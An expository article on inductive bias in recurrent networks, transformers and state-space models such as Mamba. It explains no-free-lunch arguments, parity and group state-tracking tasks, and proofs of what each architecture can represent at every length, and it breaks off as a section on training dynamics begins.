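# Inductive bias in recurrent, transformer and state-space sequence models, and how it shapes extrapolation

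## What inductive bias is, and how the three kinds of sequence model work

A sequence model is a program that reads tokens (words, bits, the moves of a game) in order and predicts something from them, usually the next token. Nearly all current sequence models are neural networks, which are formulas with very many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser changes the weights in small steps from their initial values until the predictions match the training examples. Most of these networks belong to one of three families. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one token to the next and updates it each time. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, computes each prediction from all the earlier tokens at once, without carrying a summary of them forward. A state-space model also carries a hidden state,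 but updates it by a simpler formula that graphics chips can evaluate for many tokens in parallel.

In all three kinds of sequence model, many different rules can fit the same training examples but give different outputs on other inputs, and training ends with one of them. Inductive bias is a learner's preference among the rules that fit its training data equally well. It matters most in extrapolation, meaning prediction on inputs outside the range or kind seen in training, because the training data do not constrain predictions there.

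### Two rules for the same thirty strings

Suppose an engineer trains a network on all 30 bit strings of one to four bits. Each string is labeled with its parity, which is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The rule "parity of all the bits" fits all 30 examples, and so does "parity of the first four bits", because no training string has a fifth bit.

The string 11101 contains four ones, so the first rule gives 0, but its first four bits contain three ones, so the second rule gives 1. The rules disagree whenever the bits after the fourth contain an odd number of ones, which happens in exactly half of the strings at any length above four. A network that had learned the second rule would label every training string correctly but only half of the strings at any greater length. The usual precaution of holding back some examples for testing would not reveal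 this, because both rules give the same label to every string of four bits or fewer.

These are only two of the candidates. There are 32 strings of five bits, so there are 2³², or about four billion, ways to label them, and all of them are consistent with the 30 examples.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer proved that no learner beats any other on average over all such possibilities. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls. A learner has tasted six and has to predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two bowls can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two and entirely wrong under the last, so its average error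 is 1/2. With k possible labels, the average error is (k − 1)/k, a form of the theorem stated in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Likewise, in the parity case, "all the bits" and "the first four bits" both average 50% over all four billion labellings of the five-bit strings.

The obvious objection is that giving every labelling equal weight in the average assumes that what the learner has seen carries no information about what it hasn't. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described this as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", and they add that Wolpert never justified the assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) quantify the objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Among all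 strings of a given length, fewer than two in a million have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, yet real datasets compress heavily. Goldblum and colleagues also found that untrained GPT-style language models with random weights favour simple number sequences over complicated ones. Training could preserve, distort or erase that initial preference (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026).

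A weaker statement still holds despite the objection. Any learner that takes in only data will do badly in some situation where another learner does well. So every such learner has an inductive bias, which prevents it from doing well in some learnable situations. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that even scientists' trust in cross-validation (choosing between methods by their accuracy on held-back data) must itself correspond to a bias towards some rules over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the need for bias but draw a milder conclusion. Many standard methods take a set of candidate rules as an explicit input, and one can prove that such a method does well relative to that set.

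A general preference for simplicity does not decide between the two parity rules either, because how simple a rule is depends on the machine that computes it. A machine that reads one bit at a time needs two internal states to track the parity of all the bits. It needs nine to track the parity of the first four, since it must also count to four and then ignore the remaining bits. On a longer string, a circuit with exactly four input wires can compute only the first-four rule.

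### Where the bias comes from

That dependence on the machine is the part of inductive bias that comes from architecture, the form of the network's equations. Small details of the architecture can change it. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only a transformer's nonlinearities, the curves applied to individual numbers between matrix multiplications. They learned new curves on one dataset, froze them and used them in fresh transformers trained on the same or another dataset, more than 6,000 models in all. Only 128 numbers were carried over to the fresh transformers. Curves tuned to a dataset improved results on that dataset in all seven cases, but curves tuned to school mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English and code. Tuned curves also helped more on narrower data. A model trained on all 56 types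 of mathematics question gained 1.3 percentage points from them, while models trained on single question types gained 3.5 to 7.5. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

The initial weights can matter more than the architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared four architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers. They put 430 models through meta-learning, which adjusts the initial weights over thousands of small tasks until one training step on a handful of examples is enough to learn a new task. As a baseline, they trained the same architectures from random weights. On a task of learning logical concepts from five examples, the models trained from random weights reached between 64% and 73% accuracy, depending on the architecture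 and input encoding. Those with meta-learned weights reached between 82% and 86%, and most of the gap between architectures disappeared.

The meta-trained networks did much worse outside the range of their practice tasks. In a second experiment, Bencomo and colleagues had networks infer a remainder function (n modulo m, for whole numbers n below 100) from noisy samples. They meta-trained the networks on m from 1 to 20 and tested them on m from 21 to 40. For every architecture, mean squared error was below 0.3 on the practised values and above 50 on the new ones. Given 100 samples, one of the recurrent networks had an error of about 113 from its meta-learned weights and about 22 from random weights after ten steps. With the meta-learned weights, it kept fitting curves that resembled the ones it had practised on, so in this case a strong bias from the wrong range of tasks was worse than a weak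 one.

The optimiser is a third source of inductive bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, repeating the sequence from the same initial weights with each of three optimisers. Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changes to different weights interact, produced lower-dimensional internal representations than the other two, and its network forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues offer this as an illustration more than a proof. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, where the signal is weak, the optimiser determines which of several near-optimal functions training reaches, even when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

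Bencomo and colleagues define inductive bias as whatever influences the solution other than the data. This works for a single training run, where the data are what the candidate rules have to fit. But data from an earlier run shape the weights from which the next one starts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a whole pretrained model as a learning algorithm that takes a small new dataset and returns a prediction rule. On that view, everything the model absorbed in pretraining is part of its bias.

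### Recurrent networks

The simplest recurrent network is the Elman network, from 1990. Its update is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector that represents the token at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state before that token, and hₜ is the hidden state after it. W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of weights, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Because W, U and b are the same at every step, the network can easily learn one update and reuse it. If it has learned "flip the stored parity when the bit is 1" on strings of four bits, it applies the same formula at the fifth step.

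The hidden state is also the only way earlier tokens can affect later predictions. In symbols, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, hₜ) = p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ), which means that once hₜ is known, the earlier tokens add nothing to the prediction. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that this pushes the network to work each token into its state on arrival, because it can't return to the token later. They call the effect an "induction bias", after the step in a mathematical proof that leads from one case to the next. The effect is only a tendency, because the equation doesn't prevent the hidden state from also counting to four.

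The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

fₜ, iₜ, oₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), with separate W, U and b for each gate

zₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b), again with its own weights

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ squeezes numbers to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The memory cell cₜ is a second, longer-lasting part of the state. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell to keep, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new candidate zₜ to write, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell to pass on. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell never changes, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The first LSTMs had no forget gate and kept the old cell with a fixed weight of 1. Gers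 and colleagues added the gate in 2000, according to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015).

Gating makes it easy for a model to forget gradually, at a rate that depends on the content. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 leaves about half a percent of an entry after 50 steps, while one at 0.99 leaves about 60%.

### Transformers

A transformer has no state to update. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it around attention, a weighted average over tokens. From the vector at each position t the network computes three further vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. In the form that predicts a sequence from left to right, the output at position t is

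yₜ = aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d) / (exp(qₜ·k₁/√d) + … + exp(qₜ·kₜ/√d))

The dot product qₜ·kₛ is large when the query at t points the same way as the key at s. Both vectors have d entries. The weights aₜₛ are positive and add up to 1. The sum stops at t because a causal mask removes all later positions, so no prediction can use the tokens it is supposed to predict. A full transformer computes several such averages in parallel (eight in the original), passes the results through a small network that works on one position at a time, and repeats this over many layers.

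A weighted average is indifferent to order. Swap two earlier tokens and, for the same query, the sum comes out the same. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token's vector a second vector that encodes its position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/D))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/D))

Here pos is the position, D the number of entries in the vector, and i the index of a pair of entries. Each pair is a wave, with wavelengths ranging from about 6 to 63,000 positions. For any fixed k, the encoding of position pos + k is a linear function of the encoding of pos, and "Attention Is All You Need" hypothesizes that this makes relative distances easy to learn. Position vectors learned from data gave nearly identical translation quality, but the paper keeps the waves in the hope that they will let the model extrapolate to longer sequences.

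Attention gives a transformer direct access to every past token. A signal from 200 tokens back reaches the output of an attention layer in one operation, whereas a recurrent network would have to carry it through 200 updates. But on a task like parity, a transformer doesn't have to build its answer one bit at a time. As Ebrahimi and colleagues put it, a transformer can recompute the state from the whole context at every step. Its matrices are the same at every position, but on 11101 they receive a position vector for the fifth place that they never processed in training, so neither of the two parity rules is the obvious continuation.

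### State-space models

State-space models come from control theory, where the starting point is an equation in continuous time:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t),  y(t) = C h(t)

The input x(t) is a single number, and the network runs many copies of the equation side by side, one for each entry of the token's vector. The hidden state h(t) has N entries and h′(t) is its rate of change. The matrix A governs how the state evolves by itself, B how the input enters it and C how the output y(t) depends on it. Tokens arrive one at a time, so the model converts this into steps of size Δ:

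hₜ = Ā hₜ₋₁ + B̄ xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

Ā = exp(ΔA),  B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹ (exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB

where I is the identity matrix. In a linear state-space layer such as S4, all of these are the same at every step. Substituting the update into itself gives yₜ = C B̄ xₜ + C Ā B̄ xₜ₋₁ + C Ā² B̄ xₜ₋₂ + …, so the weight on an input depends only on how long ago it arrived. This makes forgetting on a fixed schedule easy, and it allows fast parallel training, since the whole sum is a convolution.

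It also means that such a layer has no means of keeping one token and discarding the next because of what they are. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, demonstrated the problem with a task in which a model has to copy out certain tokens and skip filler placed at random between them. A plain network with S4 layers scored 18.3%. Their remedy was a selective layer, in which Δ, B and C depend on the current input. With it the same network scored 97.0%. In the notation of Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, the selective update is

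hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

The Mamba paper gives the longer formula for the input term, but Lahoti and colleagues note that the released code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses this shorter one. Because A is diagonal with negative entries and Δₜ is positive, each step multiplies each entry of the state by a factor between 0 and 1. A large Δₜ erases the state and writes in the current token, while a small one keeps the state and adds little of the token.

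Gu and Dao proved that a special case of the selective layer is exactly a gate. Take a state with one entry, A = −1 and B = 1, and let Δₜ = ln(1 + exp(z)), where z is a linear function of the input. Then exp(−Δₜ) = 1/(1 + exp(z)) = 1 − σ(z). With the longer input formula, the coefficient on the input is 1 − exp(−Δₜ) = σ(z). Writing gₜ for σ(z), the update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

This resembles the LSTM's memory cell, except that the gate depends only on the input, not on the hidden state.

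The design can extrapolate to much longer sequences on recall tasks. Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens to find the earlier occurrence of a token and repeat whatever had followed it. Mamba was still perfect at 1,048,576 tokens, while none of the alternatives generalized beyond twice the training length (memory limits kept the attention models from being tested past 16,384). Selection makes it easy to store one item and ignore the rest, as this task requires. Several large hybrid models now include layers of this general type. Mamba-3, the latest version, makes the hidden state complex-valued, so that an input can rotate the state as well as shrink it.

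### Affine and state-dependent recurrences

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, fit most of these recurrent updates into one formula:

hₜ = φ( g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) ⊙ (A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁) + b(xₜ) )

The matrix A(xₜ) and the vector b(xₜ) may depend on the input, g is a gate, and φ is a final squashing function such as tanh. If φ is absent and the gate does not depend on hₜ₋₁, the recurrence is affine, meaning that for a given input the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a constant. S4 and all versions of Mamba are affine. In a state-dependent recurrence, the local effect of the update varies with the current hidden state. The Elman network is state-dependent because of its tanh, and the LSTM because its gates take hₜ₋₁ as input. The LSTM fits the formula only loosely, since it has two coupled states. Transformers belong to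 neither class.

The difference affects what happens to a small error. An affine recurrence can compute parity with a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign at each 1-bit. On 11101 the number runs through −1, 1, −1, −1, 1 and ends on "even", the answer the all-bits rule gives. (Mamba's factor is positive, so it can't change the number's sign, which limits what Mamba can represent.) If noise moves the number from 1 to 1.1, it will be off by 0.1 at every later step. By contrast, a one-entry Elman network with W = 2 and no input has stable resting points near 0.96 and −0.96. If noise pushes its state from the upper point towards zero by 0.1, the error shrinks to about 0.02 after one step.

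### State tracking

Parity is the smallest example of state tracking, which means keeping the true state up to date while reading a sequence of changes to it. The true state consists of the facts about a task that determine what can happen next, such as the position on a chessboard. Researchers usually study the problem with groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation is associative, so only the order of the elements matters and not the bracketing. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The model reads elements x₁, x₂, … and has to report the running product

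gₜ = gₜ₋₁ · xₜ

starting from the identity.

In the parity group, C₂, the elements are 0 and 1 and the operation is addition modulo 2. Modular addition extends this to m elements arranged like the hours on a clock. Modulo 3, the inputs 1, 2, 1 give running totals of 1, 0, 1. Input order doesn't affect the final result in either group, but it does in the permutation groups, whose elements are rearrangements of k objects. S₃, for three objects, has six elements, and S₅ has 120. The notation (12) means swapping objects 1 and 2, and (123) means sending 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Chung and colleagues give an example in which the inputs (12), (23), (12) produce the states (12), (123), (13). Reversing the first two inputs would give (132) at the second step. The permutation tasks are also related to less artificial ones, since earlier work cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that composing permutations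 of five objects reduces to tracking a chess position.

Because every element has an inverse, changing any one input changes the final product, no matter how early that input came. Gradual forgetting is useful for text but doesn't help here.

### Three kinds of extrapolation

Length extrapolation is prediction on sequences longer than any seen in training, as with 11101. For state tracking, the model must apply the same update as in training, but more times.

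Extrapolation in rule can happen on strings of a length seen in training. Suppose the engineer had trained only on strings whose first bit equals their parity. "Copy the first bit" and "compute the parity" would then fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers on the string 1100, whose first bit is 1 and whose parity is 0.

Vafa and colleagues test how sequence models extrapolate to a new task. They take a model trained to predict sequences, refit it to a small dataset with a different kind of output, and look at its predictions on the remaining inputs. For example, one model was trained to predict planets' next positions, then had to learn the forces acting on them from a few examples. With so few examples, there may be no single correct answer for the remaining inputs, so accuracy is the wrong measure. They instead measure whether inputs with the same true state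 receive the same prediction (R-IB) and whether inputs with different true states can receive different predictions (D-IB).

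## Proofs about what each architecture can represent at any length

An architecture can exclude a rule before training begins. If no setting of the weights makes a network compute parity at every length, no choice of data or optimiser will train it to do so. The trained network may agree with parity on the engineer's 30 strings, and even on every string of up to 500 bits, but it will give a wrong answer at some length.

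These proofs are about whether one network with fixed weights can compute a rule correctly at every input length. At any single length, a large enough network can represent almost any rule, if only by storing all the answers. The result depends on the precision of the network's numbers, because one number with unlimited digits could hold an entire string. Under finite precision, the number of binary digits after the point stays fixed regardless of input length. Under log precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the input adds the same few bits.

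### Parity with a single number

The smallest useful recurrence has one number as its hidden state and adds no constant:

hₜ = a(xₜ) hₜ₋₁, with h₀ = 1

With a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1, this is the sign-flipping recurrence that computes parity. Its state is always 1 or −1, so the number of digits needed to store it doesn't grow with the length of the input.

When a is restricted to the range from 0 to 1, the state after a string of t ones is a(1)ᵗ. If a(1) is 1, the state never changes, and if a(1) is 0, it drops to 0 at the first token and stays there. Any value in between makes the state shrink towards zero without changing sign. With a(1) = 0.9, the states are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. An output layer could still label these alternately odd and even, but each step is smaller than the last. With 16 binary digits after the point, the steps become too small to register after about 84 ones, and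 from then on odd and even counts look the same. Sixteen more digits would extend the limit by only about 105 ones.

A model might instead try to add 1 to the state for every 1-bit and have the output layer determine whether the total is odd. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. Storing the total takes log₂(t + 1) bits after t tokens, which keeps growing with the length of the input, and the output layer has to approximate a function that jumps at every whole number.

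The general theorem comes from Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. They consider stacks of layers that multiply each entry of the state by a factor and add a constant, where both may be any smooth function of the input. If no factor is ever negative, no such stack recognises parity at all lengths with finite precision. Their version of finite precision limits only the digits after the point, so the running total would fit. However, each layer also rescales its state to a standard size before passing it on, and on a string of n ones the outputs converge as n grows. The theorem covers Mamba, whose factors lie between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the factor for a 0-bit in its own parity example as 0, which would erase the state. It has to be 1.)

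Layers like S4 fail at parity for a different reason. Their factor may be negative or complex, but it is the same for every token, so a factor of −1 would flip the sign at zeros as well as at ones. Sarrof and colleagues proved that these layers can't recognise parity, at least when the factors' angles in the complex plane are rational.

### Memory without counting

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. Sarrof and colleagues proved that models with non-negative factors can handle a regular language at finite precision exactly when it is star-free, meaning that recognising it requires no counting modulo any number. The set of strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on is star-free, because one only has to check that a string starts with 0, ends with 1 and never has the same bit twice in a row, whereas recognising strings with an even number of ones requires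 counting modulo 2.

The positive half of the theorem builds on a memory task called Flip-Flop. Instructions (write, read or ignore) alternate with bits, and the bit after a "read" has to match the bit after the most recent "write". Two layers are enough for this task. The first multiplies its state by 0 at each instruction, which clears it to record the new instruction, and by 1 at each bit, which keeps the record. The second layer therefore receives each bit together with the instruction before it. It overwrites its state with the bit if the instruction was "write" and otherwise keeps its state. Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem reduces every star-free language to a cascade of such memories.

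A Mamba model can therefore represent only one of the engineer's two rules at every length, "parity of the first four bits". That rule is star-free because the machine only has to remember a short prefix, while "parity of all the bits" is not star-free. A Mamba network trained on the 30 strings can learn the four-bit rule, or a rule that matches full parity up to some length, but it can't learn full parity for every length.

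### Negative factors and rotations

Newer recurrent models replace the list of separate factors with a matrix that mixes the entries of the state. The matrix's eigenvalues then limit what the model can represent. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ, and for a diagonal matrix the eigenvalues are the entries on the diagonal. Grazzi and colleagues proved that an affine recurrent model with finitely many layers and finite precision can solve parity only if at least one layer has, for some input, a negative or non-real eigenvalue, so mixing the entries is not enough by itself.

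Mamba multiplies its state by a factor s between 0 and 1. Their remedy is to multiply by 2s − 1 instead, which lies between −1 and 1. This requires no extra computation, and because no factor exceeds 1 in size, the state can't blow up over long inputs.

Negative eigenvalues are still not enough to count modulo 3. Suppose again that the input is a string of ones. If a layer's matrix has only real eigenvalues, then at finite precision the state eventually alternates between at most two values, but counting modulo 3 requires three. Grazzi and colleagues extended the argument to several layers and to every modulus that is not a power of two. Powers of two are an exception because stacked layers can flip signs like the digits of a binary counter. One layer flips at every 1-bit, and the next flips each time the layer below completes a cycle.

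For other moduli the state has to rotate. A third of a full turn at each 1-bit brings it back to its starting point after three ones, and a rotation has complex eigenvalues. Mamba-3 gets its rotations from a complex-valued state. Lahoti and colleagues show that in the simplest version this is the same as splitting a real-valued state into pairs of numbers and updating each pair by

hₜ = exp(ΔₜAₜ) R(Δₜθₜ) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

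Here R(ω) is the 2×2 matrix that rotates a pair through the angle ω, and θₜ depends on the current token. The full model adds a term for the previous token. For parity, each 1-bit rotates the pair through half a circle. Many transformers encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle fixed by the position, and Lahoti and colleagues proved that Mamba-3's rotation is equivalent to doing this with angles that depend on the tokens. The earlier S4 model could also rotate its state because the state was complex-valued, but Mamba and Mamba-2 dropped complex values because they had not helped with language.

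The parity example for Mamba-3 omits the factor exp(ΔₜAₜ), which complicates the claim that Mamba-3 can represent parity at every length. This factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it shrinks the state at every step. A factor of 0.999 leaves 37% of the state after 1,000 steps. A pair that only rotates therefore keeps its information forever only if the factor is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The shrinkage did no harm at the lengths Lahoti and colleagues tested, where Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scored 0.9, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

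### When the order of the inputs matters

Rotations of a single pair give the same result in any order. This suits parity and modular addition, which are Abelian groups (groups in which order never matters), but not permutations, whose order can matter. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that one diagonal layer with complex, input-dependent factors can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group is Abelian.

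Each entry of the state follows a map h → λh + b in the complex plane. The added constant b makes the proof difficult because multiplying and adding do not generally commute. If some input shrinks, stretches or steadily shifts an entry, that entry is unnecessary, because another model can track the same group with it frozen. The remaining maps are rotations, each about some centre. If two inputs rotate an entry about different centres, they can be combined to shift it. For example, a quarter turn about 0 followed by a quarter turn back about 1 moves every point by 1 + i, and repeating such moves drives the state to infinity. All inputs must therefore rotate an entry about the same centre, and such rotations commute.

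More layers help, because a later layer can read the states of the earlier ones. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that k diagonal layers can track a group G exactly when there is a chain

G = Gₖ ⊵ Gₖ₋₁ ⊵ … ⊵ G₁ ⊵ G₀ = {identity}

in which every step is Abelian. The symbol ⊵ means that the smaller group is normal in the larger one, so that ignoring differences within the smaller group leaves a group again, and it is this leftover group that has to be Abelian. For S₃, two steps are enough. The three rotations (the identity, (123) and (132)) form an Abelian group, and ignoring differences among them leaves only the question of whether a permutation is even or odd, which is parity.

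The corresponding two-layer model is small enough to run by hand. If s stands for (12) and r for (123), then (23) is sr. The first layer stores a sign, which starts positive and flips whenever the input contains an s. The second stores a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2, which starts at 0. It turns the dial by the number of r's in the input, forwards if the updated sign is positive and backwards if it is negative. On the inputs (12), (23), the sign becomes negative and then positive again, while the dial stays at 0 and then moves forward to 1. Position 1 stands for (123), the product of these two inputs in Chung and colleagues' example. With the inputs reversed, (23) makes the sign negative and turns the dial back from 0 to 2. (12) then makes the sign positive again and leaves the dial at 2, which stands for (132).

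S₅ has no such chain because it contains the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, which is not Abelian and whose only smaller normal subgroup is the identity. No number of diagonal layers can track S₅ at finite precision, even though Shakerinava and colleagues allowed the factors, the constants and the output layer to be arbitrary functions of their inputs.

### Matrices that swap entries

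Permutations become easy to track once the matrix can swap entries of the state. In DeltaNet the matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector and β lies between 0 and 1. It shrinks the part of the state that points along k and leaves the rest unchanged. Grazzi and colleagues double β, which raises its maximum to 2. At that value the matrix is a reflection, and if k is (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), it swaps the first two entries of a three-entry state. A single layer can then track even S₅, provided each token swaps at most two objects, although the running product of these swaps can still be any of the 120 permutations of five objects.

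Larger rearrangements need several swaps per token. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) therefore multiply n such matrices together for each token, each with its own k. One layer can then handle permutations that move up to n + 1 objects, so arbitrary inputs from S₅ take n = 4. Running time grows in proportion to n. Depth can partly substitute for the extra matrices. Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers, with one matrix per token, can track the rotations and reflections of any regular polygon (for a triangle, the group S₃).

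With enough matrices per token and enough layers, models of this kind can recognise every regular language. The proof by Grazzi and colleagues uses up to 2^|Q| layers for a finite automaton with |Q| states (1,024 layers for ten states), but they conjecture that far fewer are enough.

A state-dependent recurrence needs only one layer to simulate any finite-state machine, including one for S₅. The standard construction uses one hidden unit for each pair of a machine state and an input token. For parity, the pairs are (even, 0), (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 1). The unit (odd, 1) switches on if the current bit is 1 and the previously active unit leads to "odd", which is true of (even, 1) and (odd, 0). Each unit switches on only when two conditions both hold, which a single threshold can compute.

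### The conjecture behind the permutation result

An earlier proof about S₅ allows the models more precision but rests on an unproved assumption. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) assumes log precision and compares state-space models with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. NC¹ allows only simpler gates with two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger.

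Merrill and colleagues unroll each layer into one large sum that multiplies each earlier input by all the matrices that came after it. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so their products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers. In S4 the products are powers of one fixed matrix. Circuits in TC⁰ can compute both kinds of product and add up the results, so these models can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can compose these permutations at every length. The same limit was already known for transformers.

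The reduction to chess places a black rook and four black queens in a row and translates each swap of two pieces into a sequence of moves, 12 in Merrill and colleagues' example. Their result applies to moves written as a source and a target square. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the position easier to track.

Nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ as of 10 August 2026, when the entry *TC0 wires* in an online catalogue of open problems was last checked. According to the entry, a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for one of the hardest problems in NC¹, for every c above 1, would show that the two classes differ. If they were equal, the argument of Merrill and colleagues about S₅ would fail, but the finite-precision theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues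 would still hold because it does not assume that the classes differ.

Merrill and colleagues also identify two changes, either of which removes the limit and lets one layer recognise every regular language. The first is to apply a nonlinearity at every update, which turns the model into a conventional recurrent network and makes training hard to parallelise. The second is to let the entire matrix depend on the input, as DeltaProduct does in a restricted form.

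### Parallel shortcuts in transformers

A transformer could imitate a recurrent network by using one layer per token. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how much shallower the transformer can be. They define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each sequence length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T.

Every finite-state machine has a shortcut whose depth grows with log T, where T is the number of tokens. Each token stands for a function from old states to new ones, and the network can compose these functions without first computing the state they act on. The first layer composes neighbouring functions in pairs, the second composes the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so ten layers cover 1,024 tokens. This construction also works for S₅, but it needs an eleventh layer for 2,048 tokens.

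For many machines, the depth need not grow with the length of the input. To compute parity, a single attention layer can average the bits so far by weighting them equally. Multiplying the average by the number of bits gives the count of ones, and the small network after the attention layer determines whether that count is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist for every solvable machine, meaning one built from memories and counters without groups like S₅. For other machines, no constant-depth shortcut of reasonable size exists at log precision unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Two layers are enough to track an agent that moves left and right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall, however long the corridor and the sequence of moves.

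The definition lets a constant-depth network grow in size with T, and in the general construction for solvable machines, the small networks between attention layers get wider in proportion to T. For parity, a network built for strings of up to 60 bits has to give the right answer for 61 possible counts of ones, from 0 to 60, but its output for a count of 61 is left undetermined. Liu and colleagues' theorems therefore show that a transformer can fit these tasks at any length chosen in advance, which is much weaker than showing that one set of weights is right at all lengths. The shortcuts that their trained transformers found generalised poorly to unseen lengths.

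Whether a transformer with fixed weights can compute parity at all lengths depends on the assumptions made about it. Grazzi and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that it cannot, and Sarrof and colleagues cite a later construction that does.

### A memory limit on copying

Recurrent models are at a disadvantage, however, when they have to read a string and then repeat it. When the model starts writing, its hidden state contains everything it has kept of the string. A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ values. There are Kⁿ strings of length n over an alphabet of K letters, so once n log₂K exceeds B, two different strings must lead to the same state. The model then writes the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong.

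A state of 16 numbers with 16 bits each holds 256 bits. With a 26-letter alphabet, it can distinguish all strings of 54 letters but not all strings of 55. At 60 letters, it can copy at most about one string in 68 million. A larger state raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The argument doesn't depend on how the state is updated, so it applies to an LSTM as much as to Mamba.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer, by contrast, can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size. The counting argument doesn't apply to the transformer because it keeps keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the input. Mamba's success at a million tokens on Gu and Dao's recall task doesn't conflict with the limit on recurrent models, since that task requires storing only one item. Because recurrent layers have this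 weakness, Lahoti and colleagues expect most future models to combine them with attention layers.

### Whether training finds the solution

The impossibility theorems hold for any training method, but most of them do not give a length at which failure begins. Even when a theorem rules out a task, a model may perform it correctly at every length a user needs. The possibility theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal models on S₃, for which two layers provably suffice, but none trained from ordinary initial weights extrapolated. When they started one close to the hand-built solution, it learned the task and was still accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

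## Proofs about which solution training selects

If a network can represent both "parity of all the bits" and "parity of the first four bits", proofs about representation do not establish which one it learns from the 30 training strings.

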